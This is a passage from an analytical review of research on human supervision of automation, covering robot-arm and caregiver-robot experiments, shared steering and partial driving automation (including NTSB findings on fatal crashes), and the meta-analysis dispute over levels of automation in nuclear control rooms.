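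Because supervisory control was also faster, total viewing time fell more sharply than the percentage of time spent looking. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 82 seconds of looking under manual control and 21 seconds under supervisory control, the latter being 3.5 seconds for each of the six actions. That may be enough time to see that a red object is in the wrong box, but too little to compare two numbers on small labels.

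Looking less isn't necessarily a sign of complacency, because the robot made no errors in this part for participants to miss. Twelve of the thirteen participants preferred supervisory control. Lin and colleagues gave time pressure a weight of zero in the workload score, so feeling rushed to approve actions would not have raised a participant's score.

The same participants then worked with autonomy that made one, two or three errors in each set of six actions. It chose the wrong object or box in some trials, and missed the object or placed it off target in others. Participants had to notice and correct each error before confirming the action, because a completed error could not be undone and the trial then counted as a failure.

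Of 78 trials in each mode, 5 failed under shared control and 7 under supervisory control. These numbers are far too small to show that the more engaged participants caught more errors. If the two modes were equally safe and the 12 failures fell between them at random, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 7 would occur about 77 per cent of the time. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points in favour of supervisory control to 11 points in favour of shared control.

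Even these figures are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the trials were independent, although the same 13 people produced them all. If the true failure rates were 6.4 and 9.0 per cent, as in the sample, an experiment would need about 1,700 trials in each mode to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Lin and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this difference.

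A failed trial also doesn't necessarily mean that the participant missed an error. Lin and colleagues counted a trial as failed whether the autonomy or the participant's manual control caused the mistake. A participant could notice a bad grasp, take over and drop the object, and the failure would look the same in the results as one caused by not noticing.

The results set an upper limit on how many errors participants missed. Each mode contained 156 planned errors (13 people, two types of error, and 1 + 2 + 3 errors of each type). Only failed trials can contain uncorrected errors, and each can contain at most three. Participants therefore dealt with at least 135 of the 156 errors (87 per cent) under supervisory control and at least 141 (90 per cent) under shared control.

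These rates are high, but participants had two advantages that a supervisor who sees one wrong object a week lacks. Every trial contained an error, and on average one action in three was wrong. The screen also displayed the order of the objects, so participants could easily look up the right answer.

Some participants said they felt more engaged and better able to detect and respond to errors when using shared control. The study did not measure error detection separately, so it is unclear whether they were right.

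Frequent errors led only some participants to favor manual control. When asked about occasional errors, 12 of the 13 still preferred supervisory control, while for frequent errors five preferred supervisory control and five preferred manual. In practice, participants using supervisory control usually left five or six of the six actions to the robot and intervened only to fix mistakes, although a few stopped relying on the autonomy when errors were frequent.

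The effort of correcting an error seemed to matter more. Twelve of the thirteen participants were more willing to use the autonomy when it missed a grasp than when it picked the wrong object, because a missed grasp took less work to fix. This preference is sensible in a sorting task but a poor guide to safety, since an error such as picking the wrong bottle can be easy to fix and very hard to see.

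### A caregiver's robot

Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, tested whether the best level of automation depends on how complex the task is. Twenty people, nearly all from a university, played a caregiver who drove a video robot around an older person's flat to look for problems. A humanoid robot played the older person.

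With less automation, participants steered by pointing at the floor in the video, and the robot slowed down near obstacles. With more automation, they clicked a place on a map, and the robot planned the route and drove there. They could return to steering at any time, so this second condition did not test autonomous driving alone.

In the easy task, they found the resident, exchanged greetings and drove back to the charging station. In the hard task, they had to find the resident's charger, check the front door and kitchen tap, look for objects on the floor that could cause a fall, drive back and check that a charger was plugged in.

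| Result | Easy task, assisted steering | Easy task, autonomous driving | Hard task, assisted steering | Hard task, autonomous driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of performance (1–5) | 3.74 | 4.32 | 4.50 | 4.16 |
| Frustration (1–5) | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.32 |
| People who completed every subtask | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

Olatunji and colleagues conclude that more automation improved performance in the easy task and less automation improved it in the hard task. The ratings fit this conclusion, as participants felt more successful and less frustrated with autonomous driving in the easy task, and the reverse was true in the hard task.

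The number of people who completed every subtask doesn't support a reversal in actual performance. Slightly more people finished the easy task with assisted steering, and slightly more finished the hard task with autonomous driving. These differences of two people and one person are too small to establish the opposite pattern. The counts are also hard to interpret because Olatunji and colleagues credited a trial to assisted steering if the participant had switched and steered for more than half of the task.

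The self-ratings also need some caution. For mental demand, the article reports a significant interaction between task and level (F(1, 73) = 1.589, p = 0.009), but that F value corresponds to a p of about 0.21, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The interactions for performance and frustration don't have this problem.

In the hard task, participants were sent to find an object on the floor, but only nine of the 20 noticed it when using autonomous driving, and eight when using assisted steering. Some skipped the floor check, apparently because they thought they had already seen most of the floor on the way. Olatunji and colleagues note that participants' ratings of their awareness did not match the objects they missed. People usually don't know when they have missed something, so self-ratings are a weaker measure here than questions whose answers a researcher can check, as in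 SAGAT.

The object on the floor was a hazard in the flat, not an automation error, but the robot also made real errors. Its laser scanner measured distance in a single horizontal plane and missed some objects that stuck out above or below it, so the robot occasionally hit things while driving itself. These collisions were probably the closest thing to silent errors in the study, since the robot hadn't detected anything in the way. Olatunji and colleagues left them out of the performance measures and counted collisions only under assisted steering, where three people had one in the easy task and four in the hard task. The study therefore can't show which mode was safer, or whether anyone anticipated an autonomous collision.

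### Who changes the level

A fixed level of automation may suit only part of a job. In the caregiver study, 12 of the 20 participants switched from autonomous driving to steering, about twice per trial on average. Nine did so in the hard task and three in the easy one. Some took over because the robot was stuck or in the wrong position. Others feared a collision, could not tell what the robot was doing, or wanted to undo a wrong instruction they had given. Six returned to autonomous driving once they had dealt with the problem, and the other six kept switching until the end.

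A person who controls the switch can act on doubts that the machine cannot detect, such as a suspicion that the robot is about to hit a table. This helps only if she suspects a problem and can switch easily. In the caregiver study, one click on the video picture was enough to switch, whereas 3 of Lin and colleagues' 13 participants disliked high autonomy because switching to correct an error was tedious.

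Signal detection theory suggests that this tedium can reduce error detection, because it raises the penalty for a false alarm and an ideal observer then needs stronger evidence before stepping in. In the earlier example, with 10 per cent wrong grasps, a d′ of 2 and equal penalties for misses and false alarms, the observer caught 46 per cent of errors and stopped 1.8 per cent of correct grasps. If the penalty for a false alarm were halved, the observer would catch about 60 per cent of errors and stop 4 per cent of correct grasps.

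The alternative is adaptive automation, in which the machine changes the level during the task, for example when the operator's workload is high or her performance is poor. *Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025) compared switching by the operator with switching by the robot. Participants guided a robot through a simulated office while doing a second task, alternating between steering the robot and monitoring it. They worked more efficiently and had a lower workload when the robot controlled the switch, but reported more awareness of the situation when they controlled it themselves.

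This trade-off resembles the one between low and high levels of automation, so adaptive switching does not avoid the choice. Awareness was also self-rated, and self-ratings were unreliable in the caregiver study. The other main measures were completion time, collisions, performance on the second task and time spent steering, none of which shows how many automation errors people noticed.

Evidence on noticing failures is also limited elsewhere. *Adaptive Automation*, a review by O'Hara and Higgins (2020) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that adaptive automation generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. The review also found that it helped operators recognise and recover from automation failures, but described the research on this as limited.

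Robot-controlled switching may help less with silent errors than with other problems, because the robot can hand over only when its sensors or its own confidence estimate indicate trouble. Such a handover alerts the technician to a potential error that would otherwise be silent, but the robot can't do this when it has misread a label with high confidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 grasps would be wrong, and the software hands the technician the 40 with the lowest confidence estimates, including 6 of the 10. She has a good chance of getting those six right. The other 960 grasps include four errors, a rate of about 0.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the original 1,000.

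This is an improvement, but it leaves her with less reason to watch. With a d′ of 2 and equal costs, an ideal observer would catch about 4 per cent of these rarer errors, compared with 10 per cent before. An employer who introduced such a system should expect fewer wrong bottles but should not count on the technician to catch the ones that remain.

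## Driving: shared steering and partial automation

Unlike a technician using an ordinary joystick, a driver can feel through the steering wheel when the machine's steering conflicts with their own. Researchers can also compare simulator experiments with everyday driving, because many people already own cars that steer and brake for part of a journey.

### What the driver feels

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the angle that the machine intends. The torque, or turning force, grows with the gap between that angle and the actual one:

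torque = K × (intended angle − actual angle)

K is the stiffness of the guidance. When the driver and machine agree, the gap is small and the driver feels almost no force from the steering wheel. When they disagree, the wheel pushes against the driver's hands, and the driver can overrule the machine by pushing harder. In *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, Wang, Na and colleagues (2020) class this as direct shared control because the steering wheel still sets the angle of the front wheels. In indirect shared control, software blends the driver's and machine's commands.

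Suppose a car is travelling at 90 km/h on a straight road, and the software mistakes an old roadworks line for the edge of the lane and aims for a wheel angle of 10 degrees to the left. Until the driver reacts, her arms resist with a spring stiffness of 0.4 newton metres (N·m) per degree, so the wheel settles at 10 × K/(K + 0.4) degrees, where K is the stiffness of the guidance in the same units. The table compares weak and strong guidance, using invented but plausible values.

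| | Weak guidance (K = 0.1 N·m per degree) | Strong guidance (K = 1 N·m per degree) |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel angle before she reacts | 2° | 7° |
| Torque she feels at that angle | 0.8 N·m | 2.9 N·m |
| Sideways drift after one second | 0.3 m | 0.9 m |
| Torque needed to hold the wheel straight | 1 N·m | 10 N·m |

The drift calculation assumes that the front wheels turn one degree for every 15 degrees the steering wheel turns, that the axles are 2.8 metres apart, and that the tyres neither slip nor pull the steering wheel back to the centre.

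A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side. If the driver starts to correct after one second, she still has most of that margin with weak guidance. With strong guidance, the car has already crossed the line by then, and she needs ten times as much torque to straighten the wheel. Stronger guidance makes the error easier to notice but harder to undo, as in the joystick example.

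If the driver's hands are limp, they turn with the wheel and she feels almost no force. The car then drifts about 1.3 metres in the first second at either stiffness.

Strong guidance is better when the driver makes the mistake, for example because she is nodding off. How stiff the guidance should be therefore depends on whether the driver or the machine is more likely to be wrong, and on which mistakes do more harm.

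Drivers can also feel incorrect steering by the automation through the wheel more easily than they can feel that the automation has stopped steering. The automation applies almost no torque when its steering matches the driver's and none when it has stopped working, so a driver on a straight road may not feel the difference until the next curve.

### Sharing or taking turns

For about ten years, de Winter and colleagues held classroom debates on whether drivers should share or trade control with the machine. David Abbink argued for sharing it through the steering wheel, Joost de Winter argued for trading it, and Bastiaan Petermeijer looked for a middle position.

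They agreed on the pitfalls of automation, including behavioural adaptation, in which people offset a safety gain by taking more risk. For example, ships with radar sailed faster.

Abbink blames these pitfalls on traded control. He thinks it works in aviation because pilots are selected and trained, fly in pairs and usually have more time to deal with a problem. Ordinary drivers have little training and perhaps a second or two to react. If they share the steering with the machine, they can feel its limits and correct it without switching it off. He argues that they should stay involved in steering as long as the law holds them responsible for the automation's failures.

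His best evidence is a 2008 simulator experiment by Flemisch and others, in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. Every driver who had handed over the steering left the road, while those with haptic shared control stayed in their lane. This doesn't show that the second group noticed the failure. They had their hands on the wheel and were steering, so they could have followed the curve without realising that the guidance had gone. The guidance also disappeared rather than pushing them the wrong way.

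De Winter replies that such a failure at such a moment is rare, and that shared steering improves ordinary driving only slightly. On a narrow simulated road, it reduced the average distance from the centre of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres. In the same study, drivers went at 113 km/h with the guidance and 106 km/h without it, although the researchers could prevent this increase by weakening the guidance at high speed. De Winter also expects conflicts when the driver wants to change lanes and the machine steers to stay in the lane.

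His best evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and others (2020). The machine either steered around a pedestrian, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter uses the results to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the machine steers correctly in 99 per cent of them and into traffic in the other 1 per cent:

| Who steers | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
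|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak guidance | 228 |

The machine's 10 collisions were the 1 per cent of cases in which it steered into traffic. Drivers could not intervene because the experiment had disconnected their steering wheel. Even when the machine steered correctly, drivers with strong guidance must have crashed about 5 per cent of the time, and those with weak guidance about 22 per cent, because their own steering interfered with the machine's.

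De Winter adds that the machine alone would still do better if it were wrong in a quarter of emergencies. If this is true of strong guidance, drivers must have crashed in at least about 86 per cent of the cases in which it pushed them towards oncoming traffic. They could presumably feel the push but rarely overcame it in time. Strong guidance thus seems to give little protection against the machine's worst errors.

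This is a good argument for letting a machine act alone in the last second before a crash. It applies less to ordinary driving, where a supervisor may have several seconds to notice an error. The estimate also leaves out false swerves, made when there is no emergency. Because emergencies are very rare, even occasional false swerves could cancel much of the benefit. Abbink would exclude emergency systems from the debate because they act only at the last moment and nobody relies on them for normal driving. De Winter accuses him of using a definition to exclude counterexamples.

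Petermeijer thinks the choice between trading and sharing control depends on the surroundings. He favours trading on a motorway where the machine can give long notice before it hands over. Mercedes-Benz, for example, limited its system to certain motorway sections and to 60 km/h so that it could give drivers ten seconds' notice. He favours sharing in busier places, where the machine may reach its limits unexpectedly. But the machine gives no notice of a silent error on any road, so a simple road helps only by making such errors rarer.

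He also points out that there is little evidence that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel pay attention to the road. Few experiments have compared shared and traded control directly. In one test-track experiment, both systems used the same software, which steered too close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off, while those with shared control corrected the path against the resistance of the wheel. The drivers preferred shared control, but a parked car straight ahead is easy to see, so the test provides little evidence about less visible errors.

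### Supervising a car that steers itself

Most systems on sale that both steer and control speed are classed as partial automation, or level 2 on SAE's scale. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and step in when necessary, even if the car lets her take her hands off the wheel.

Early pooled results suggested that automating both steering and speed makes driving much less demanding. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, combined 32 studies of self-reported workload. Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 when the car controlled both steering and speed. In 12 studies, drivers also did tasks on a display at their own pace. They completed 12 per cent more tasks with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 161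 per cent more when the car also steered.

The large drop in workload depends heavily on one research group's results. Of the 15 experiments that compared this fuller automation with manual driving, six came from Young and Stanton, and in those the average workload fell from 61 to 15. In the other nine, it fell only from 38 to 28. Young and Stanton gave their drivers a side task, which is much easier when the car does the steering.

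*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and excluded systems that let drivers stop supervising. It expressed each difference from manual driving in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In this table, a positive number means more of the behaviour with partial automation.

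| Measure | Independent samples | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 26 | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road and mirrors | 17 | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side tasks, all studies | 10 | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Side tasks, simulators | 3 | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side tasks, real roads | 7 | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

On average, partial automation made no clear difference to workload. Self-reported workload fell by 0.58 in the five studies that gave drivers a side task in both modes, but showed no clear change in the twelve that didn't. This difference may explain much of the contrast with the 2014 results. Supervising the car seems to be about as demanding as driving it, unless the driver also has a side task.

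The result for glances is the most reliable of the three. It held both for glances at the instrument panel and for those elsewhere off the road. Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, for workload and side tasks but not for glances. The overall increase in side tasks also comes mainly from three simulator samples, and people may be more willing to pick up a phone in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them.

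Longer studies on real roads have found mixed results. Noble and others recorded 19 drivers for up to a year. With the automation on, the drivers spent more time looking away from the road. They were no more likely to do side tasks overall, but more likely to browse on their phones. Dunn and others followed two groups of drivers for at least a year, and only one group did more visual and manual side tasks with the automation on.

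None of these measures counts the automation errors that drivers missed. Looking away can also be harmless, or even useful if the driver is checking for hazards. In one study that de Winter and colleagues reviewed in 2014, soldiers in a convoy who had to look for objects along the route spotted 47 per cent of them with automation and 39 per cent when driving by hand. In another, drivers with visual side tasks noticed 63 per cent of sudden roadside objects with automation and 77 per cent without it. How well drivers notice objects seems to depend more on what they do with their spare attention than on how much of it they have.

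### A stopped car in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at nearly 75 miles an hour on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. Its BlueCruise system was controlling the steering and speed while the driver looked for a charging station. The car hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. According to AP's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*, investigators found no evidence that either the Ford's driver or its automated systems tried to brake or swerve.

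*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers this crash and a similar one in Philadelphia. It concludes that the San Antonio driver failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and that he was distracted because he relied too much on the automation. Ford pointed out that the investigation had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). But a system can work as designed and still not respond to a stopped car. Michael Graham, the NTSB's vice chair, said that some of these systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles and that manufacturers tell drivers so only in the owner's manual.

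The case shows that a supervising driver can miss an error that leads directly to a fatal crash, even when the car monitors the driver's attention. A witness had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda, which suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided it too. She said its lights were off, but camera footage indicated that at least one taillight was on.

A single crash can't show how often drivers miss such errors. Even if supervising drivers caught 999 of every 1,000, investigators would mainly see the one they missed. The crash also can't show that this driver would have watched the road if he had been steering, because people look at navigation screens in ordinary cars too. The finding of overreliance is a judgement about why he looked away. The studies of glances make that judgement more plausible but don't prove it in his case.

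The causes of the Philadelphia crash were even harder to separate. The NTSB attributed it to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It linked the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of the automation. The driver was also going about 27 miles an hour over the limit in a work zone, and the NTSB faulted Ford for allowing such speeds with the system on.

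Early accounts of a crash may be wrong about who was in control. After a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software had been on. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. Investigators depend on vehicle data to establish who was in control, but US rules don't require these systems to record data during a crash.

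### Watching the driver

Manufacturers try to keep supervising drivers attentive with driver monitoring, usually a camera that tracks the driver's face or eyes and a warning if she looks away too long. In its 2026 findings, quoted in Collision Repair Mag, the NTSB concluded that Ford's version "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". The system missed some glances away from the road. Monitoring is difficult partly because even a short glance can be dangerous. At 75 miles an hour, a car covers 67 metres in two seconds. A system that ignores short glances can therefore miss a dangerous one, but warning drivers about every glance would mean warning them for checking their mirrors.

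A camera also can't show whether the driver has taken in what is in front of her. Monitoring where they looked would not have identified the students who opened every relevant reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Better monitoring could reduce phone use and long glances at the navigation screen, but it would help less with a driver who is watching the road and thinking about something else.

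The NTSB recommended better monitoring and federal performance standards for partial automation. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that drivers using these systems are much more likely to focus on phones or screens. The pooled glance data support her concern, but road studies of side tasks found only a small and uncertain difference. She also called the systems convenience features rather than safety improvements. Two crashes can't establish that, because the effect on safety depends on how many crashes the systems prevent as well as how many they contribute to.

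Driving automation also sometimes fails without giving the warning it should. In 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration stepped up an investigation that could lead to a recall of 3.2 million Teslas. According to Condon, the investigation began after crashes in which the self-driving feature failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. Drivers who rely on that alert then have to notice that the cameras can't see the road well enough, while their own view is also poor.

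## Pooled results and the dispute over professional operators

Few experiments on levels of automation are large enough to test the routine-failure trade-off on their own. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The 18 included those using the box task, the icing aid, the space arm and the life-support simulation.

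### Turning experiments into ranks

The experiments measured performance in units as different as seconds, correct decisions and eliminated boxes, and few reported effect sizes in a comparable form. The team therefore converted everything to ranks. Manual control got rank 0, and the automated versions got ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, from least to most automated. The team then ranked the same versions by how well people performed with them. Two versions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

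Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. The calculation subtracts the number of pairs of versions that the rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides the result by a number that allows for ties. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, a laboratory might test three automated versions of the technician's arm and find that she works significantly faster with the most automated version than with either of the others, with no significant difference between those two. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs and the third is a tie, so tau is 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. If no difference is significant, the experiment scores 0.

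The team averaged the taus, weighting all experiments equally regardless of size, and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

Tau doesn't measure the size of an effect, so automation that saves one second can score as high as automation that saves a minute. A small experiment can also score 0 because its differences aren't statistically significant, even if they are all in the predicted direction. The team acknowledged that it might have underestimated some trends for this reason.

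### What the averages show

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p | Results of single experiments as automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 | 12 better, 3 no relation, 1 worse |
| Main task after a return to manual | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 5 worse, 3 no relation, 1 better |
| Routine performance on a side task | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 | 3 better, 5 no relation |
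| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 6 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 5 lower, 4 no relation, 2 higher |

The benefit to routine work is well supported. The other averages are less secure, partly because the team used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect in only one direction. A two-sided test would give a p of about 0.06 for the return-to-manual result. The workload result is weaker than reported, because the t value in the team's table (−1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.11, twice the printed figure.

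None of these rows measures error detection. The return-to-manual row covers complete breakdowns. When people followed wrong advice, or failed to act because an aid gave no warning, the team counted these errors as lost situation awareness and combined them with direct measures such as SAGAT. Yet NASA's training slides on the trade-off list failure to notice a problem first among the reasons people cope badly when automation fails.

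In the life-support experiment, the score for situation awareness is −0.71. The method gives exactly this score when people working by hand do better than three aided groups that don't differ from one another, which was the pattern for wrong diagnoses in this experiment. The score can therefore look like strong evidence that awareness falls as automation increases when it reflects only the effect of having an aid at all. Such a result doesn't help a designer choose between a modest aid and a powerful one.

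### The step from informing to choosing

The team looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Training, the number of side tasks and the participants' expertise made no visible difference, but the stage of automation did. Six experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also chose an action. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual. (The six routine scores in the team's own table average about +0.74, so one of these figures is slightly off.)

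The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to automation failures once the automation makes some of the choices. They suggested that this could be explained by the generation effect, a finding from memory research that people remember what they produced better than what they only read. By this account, an operator who chooses each action would know more about the state of the system when she has to take over.

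The value of −0.90 is much less reliable than it appears, because only two of the six experiments provided return-to-manual data. Both came from the group that included Onnasch and Manzey, and one was a study of sleep loss. The other was the life-support experiment, in which only the students whose aid had also carried out the repairs did slightly worse when they returned to manual control. The harm in that experiment therefore appeared one step later than the proposed boundary.

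### The case against the middle

The 2014 team rejected "medium is best" as a general rule. If each increase in automation improves routine work but makes it harder to return to manual control, no level brings the benefit without the drawback, and the right choice depends on how much each matters. The team recommended only that people keep at least part of choosing and carrying out actions where manual takeover is a serious concern.

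Their ranks cannot establish that every increase in automation does harm, though. Tau could be negative whether the harm grows evenly or appears all at once at the last step, and the team conceded that it could not tell whether the relationship was linear. If most of the harm does begin when the machine starts choosing, a designer who stops just short of that point gets part of the benefit with little of the harm. That medium level of automation might well be best for that task.

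Choosing a level requires actual costs and failure rates. Suppose a task takes 60 seconds with arm A, plus an extra 30 seconds if the software fails. With the more automated arm B it takes 40 seconds, plus an extra 300 if the software fails, because the technician has lost track of the rack and is out of practice. If the software fails with probability p, the average times are

A: 60 + 30p  B: 40 + 300p

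B is faster when the failure probability p is below about 7.4 per cent (270p < 20). If 1 per cent of tasks fail, B takes 43 seconds on average and A takes about 60. If 10 per cent fail, B takes 70 seconds and A takes 63.

This calculation assumes that the technician notices every failure. Suppose instead that some failures are silent errors, and that each one she misses adds 3,000 seconds because the laboratory has to repeat an analysis. If she misses one failure in ten with A and half with B, the average failure adds 327 seconds with A and 1,650 with B. B is then better only if fewer than about 1.5 per cent of tasks fail. The miss rates matter more here than the speed of recovery, but the pooled results don't include them.

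### Four studies in nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2018 that the meta-analysis relied too heavily on students. Only four of its 18 experiments used other participants, and in one of these they were military personnel working outside their expertise. Among the nine experiments on return to manual, the only one with professionals involved air traffic controllers, and it found no relation. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the trade-off might hold for simple laboratory tasks, and predicted that it would look stronger without the four non-student experiments. Excluding them does make it look stronger, with averages of about +0.66 for routine performance, −0.38 for return to manual and −0.40 for situation awareness.

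Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence came from simulators of whole nuclear plants. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they describe four studies that led to their "disillusionment" with levels of automation.

In the earliest study, from 1998, experts had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the sorting by counting the automatic devices that acted in each scenario, timing them and subtracting the operators' manual interventions. A plant has many such devices, including controllers that hold a temperature steady and protections that shut equipment down. Different formulas could produce almost any classification. This is a problem for designers as well as researchers, because they can't apply a rule about high automation without knowing which systems are highly automated.

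Researchers in a 2009 study looked for operators who had fallen out of the loop. Automation took a simulated plant from cold to half power, and crews stepped in when something failed. An expert observer pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track of what was happening, and the researchers also searched recordings, simulator logs, awareness scores and interviews. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew appeared to be in the loop. After experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. But the study varied displays and staffing rather than the amount of automation, so it can't show whether crews would have done better with less automation.

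The two remaining studies, both from 2002, tested software that guides operators through written procedures. On a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p = 0.014) but had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the software. The slides describe them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another. Judging from the statistics, there were at most about thirteen participants, so a harmful effect could easily have gone undetected.

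The dispute centres on Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews of three used a manual version of the procedure software and three increasingly automated versions. Each session began with a test of the plant's pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes and involved opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. Later in the session, a disturbance and then a reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the stuck valve caused trouble again.

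Crews' awareness scores rose with more automation, and neither workload nor their handling of the failure differed significantly between versions. The trade-off predicts instead that crews with more automation would be less aware and would handle the failure worse.

### Five objections and the replies

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and returned to several of the points in 2024.

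The objection with the widest consequences is that a pilot valve failed while the procedure software worked as designed. Wickens and colleagues wanted to see the software become unavailable, recommend a wrong step, or fail to report a critical state of the relief system. Software designed to help people manage faults might well do so when it is working, so a null result would not count against the trade-off.

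Jamieson and Skraaning's own earlier tables give this some support. In 2018 they listed a null result for this experiment under routine performance and left the columns for performance after a failure empty. By 2020 they were describing null results as findings about failure performance. They replied that automation in real plants often stops being useful because something beneath it has broken, and that operators don't care which part is to blame. This is a convincing description of plants, but the experiment still provides no evidence about wrong recommendations. The software also visibly got stuck, which gave the crews a clue that something was wrong.

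Wickens and colleagues also criticized the measure of awareness. After each session, the operators rated how important eight process values had been, and the researchers scored how closely these ratings matched those of experts. Such ratings don't show whether an operator knew the current state of the process, since someone can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

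Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself included very indirect measures. Both points are fair. They also explained that their questionnaire was developed from an eye-tracking method whose scores had correlated moderately with an established awareness test in two studies. Those correlations, however, are evidence for the eye-tracking method rather than the questionnaire. Shayne Loft, a psychologist who joined the discussion in 2024, sided with Wickens on this point but accepted that researchers can't easily pause a full simulation to ask questions.

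The awareness result is also statistically weaker than it first appears. The 2018 slides report F(3, 63) = 2.68 and p = 0.05 with an effect size of 0.30, which would mean that automation accounted for 30 per cent of the relevant variation. But that F value corresponds to about 11 per cent. The higher figure belongs to a narrower test of whether awareness rose in a straight line from the least to the most automated version.

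Other results from the same experiment point the opposite way. As automation increased, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties and poorer cooperation with the software, with effect sizes of 0.20 and 0.41. Wickens and colleagues complained that Jamieson and Skraaning had discounted these ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the trade-off does not predict how people feel, and that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. The caregiver study showed that ratings are weak evidence of performance, but a questionnaire about the importance of process values is hardly a more direct measure of it. It seems inconsistent to base a strong conclusion on the questionnaire and set the ratings aside.

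Another objection was that eight crews are too few. With eight crews, a comparison of two versions has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between the crews' paired scores. Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the experiment may have been underpowered and added data from two further scenarios in the same series. They put the power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent, and the differences remained far from significant (p = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for task performance). Because power depends on the size of the effect being sought, the larger analysis makes a large effect unlikely but is weaker evidence against a small one.

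Finally, the experiment did not measure routine performance, although the trade-off concerns both routine work and failures. This objection is correct but matters less than the others, because if more automation had clearly harmed the crews' handling of failures, nobody would have dismissed the finding for lack of routine data.

Other nuclear research doesn't settle the dispute. *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. At the highest level of automation, people performed well and had a lower workload but were less aware of the situation, much as the trade-off predicts for automation that works. Workload results can also depend on how workload is measured. In another simulation of a nuclear plant, participants at the higher level of automation responded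 faster to a second task, which suggests a lower workload, but their self-ratings and heart rate indicated a higher one.

### What a null result is worth

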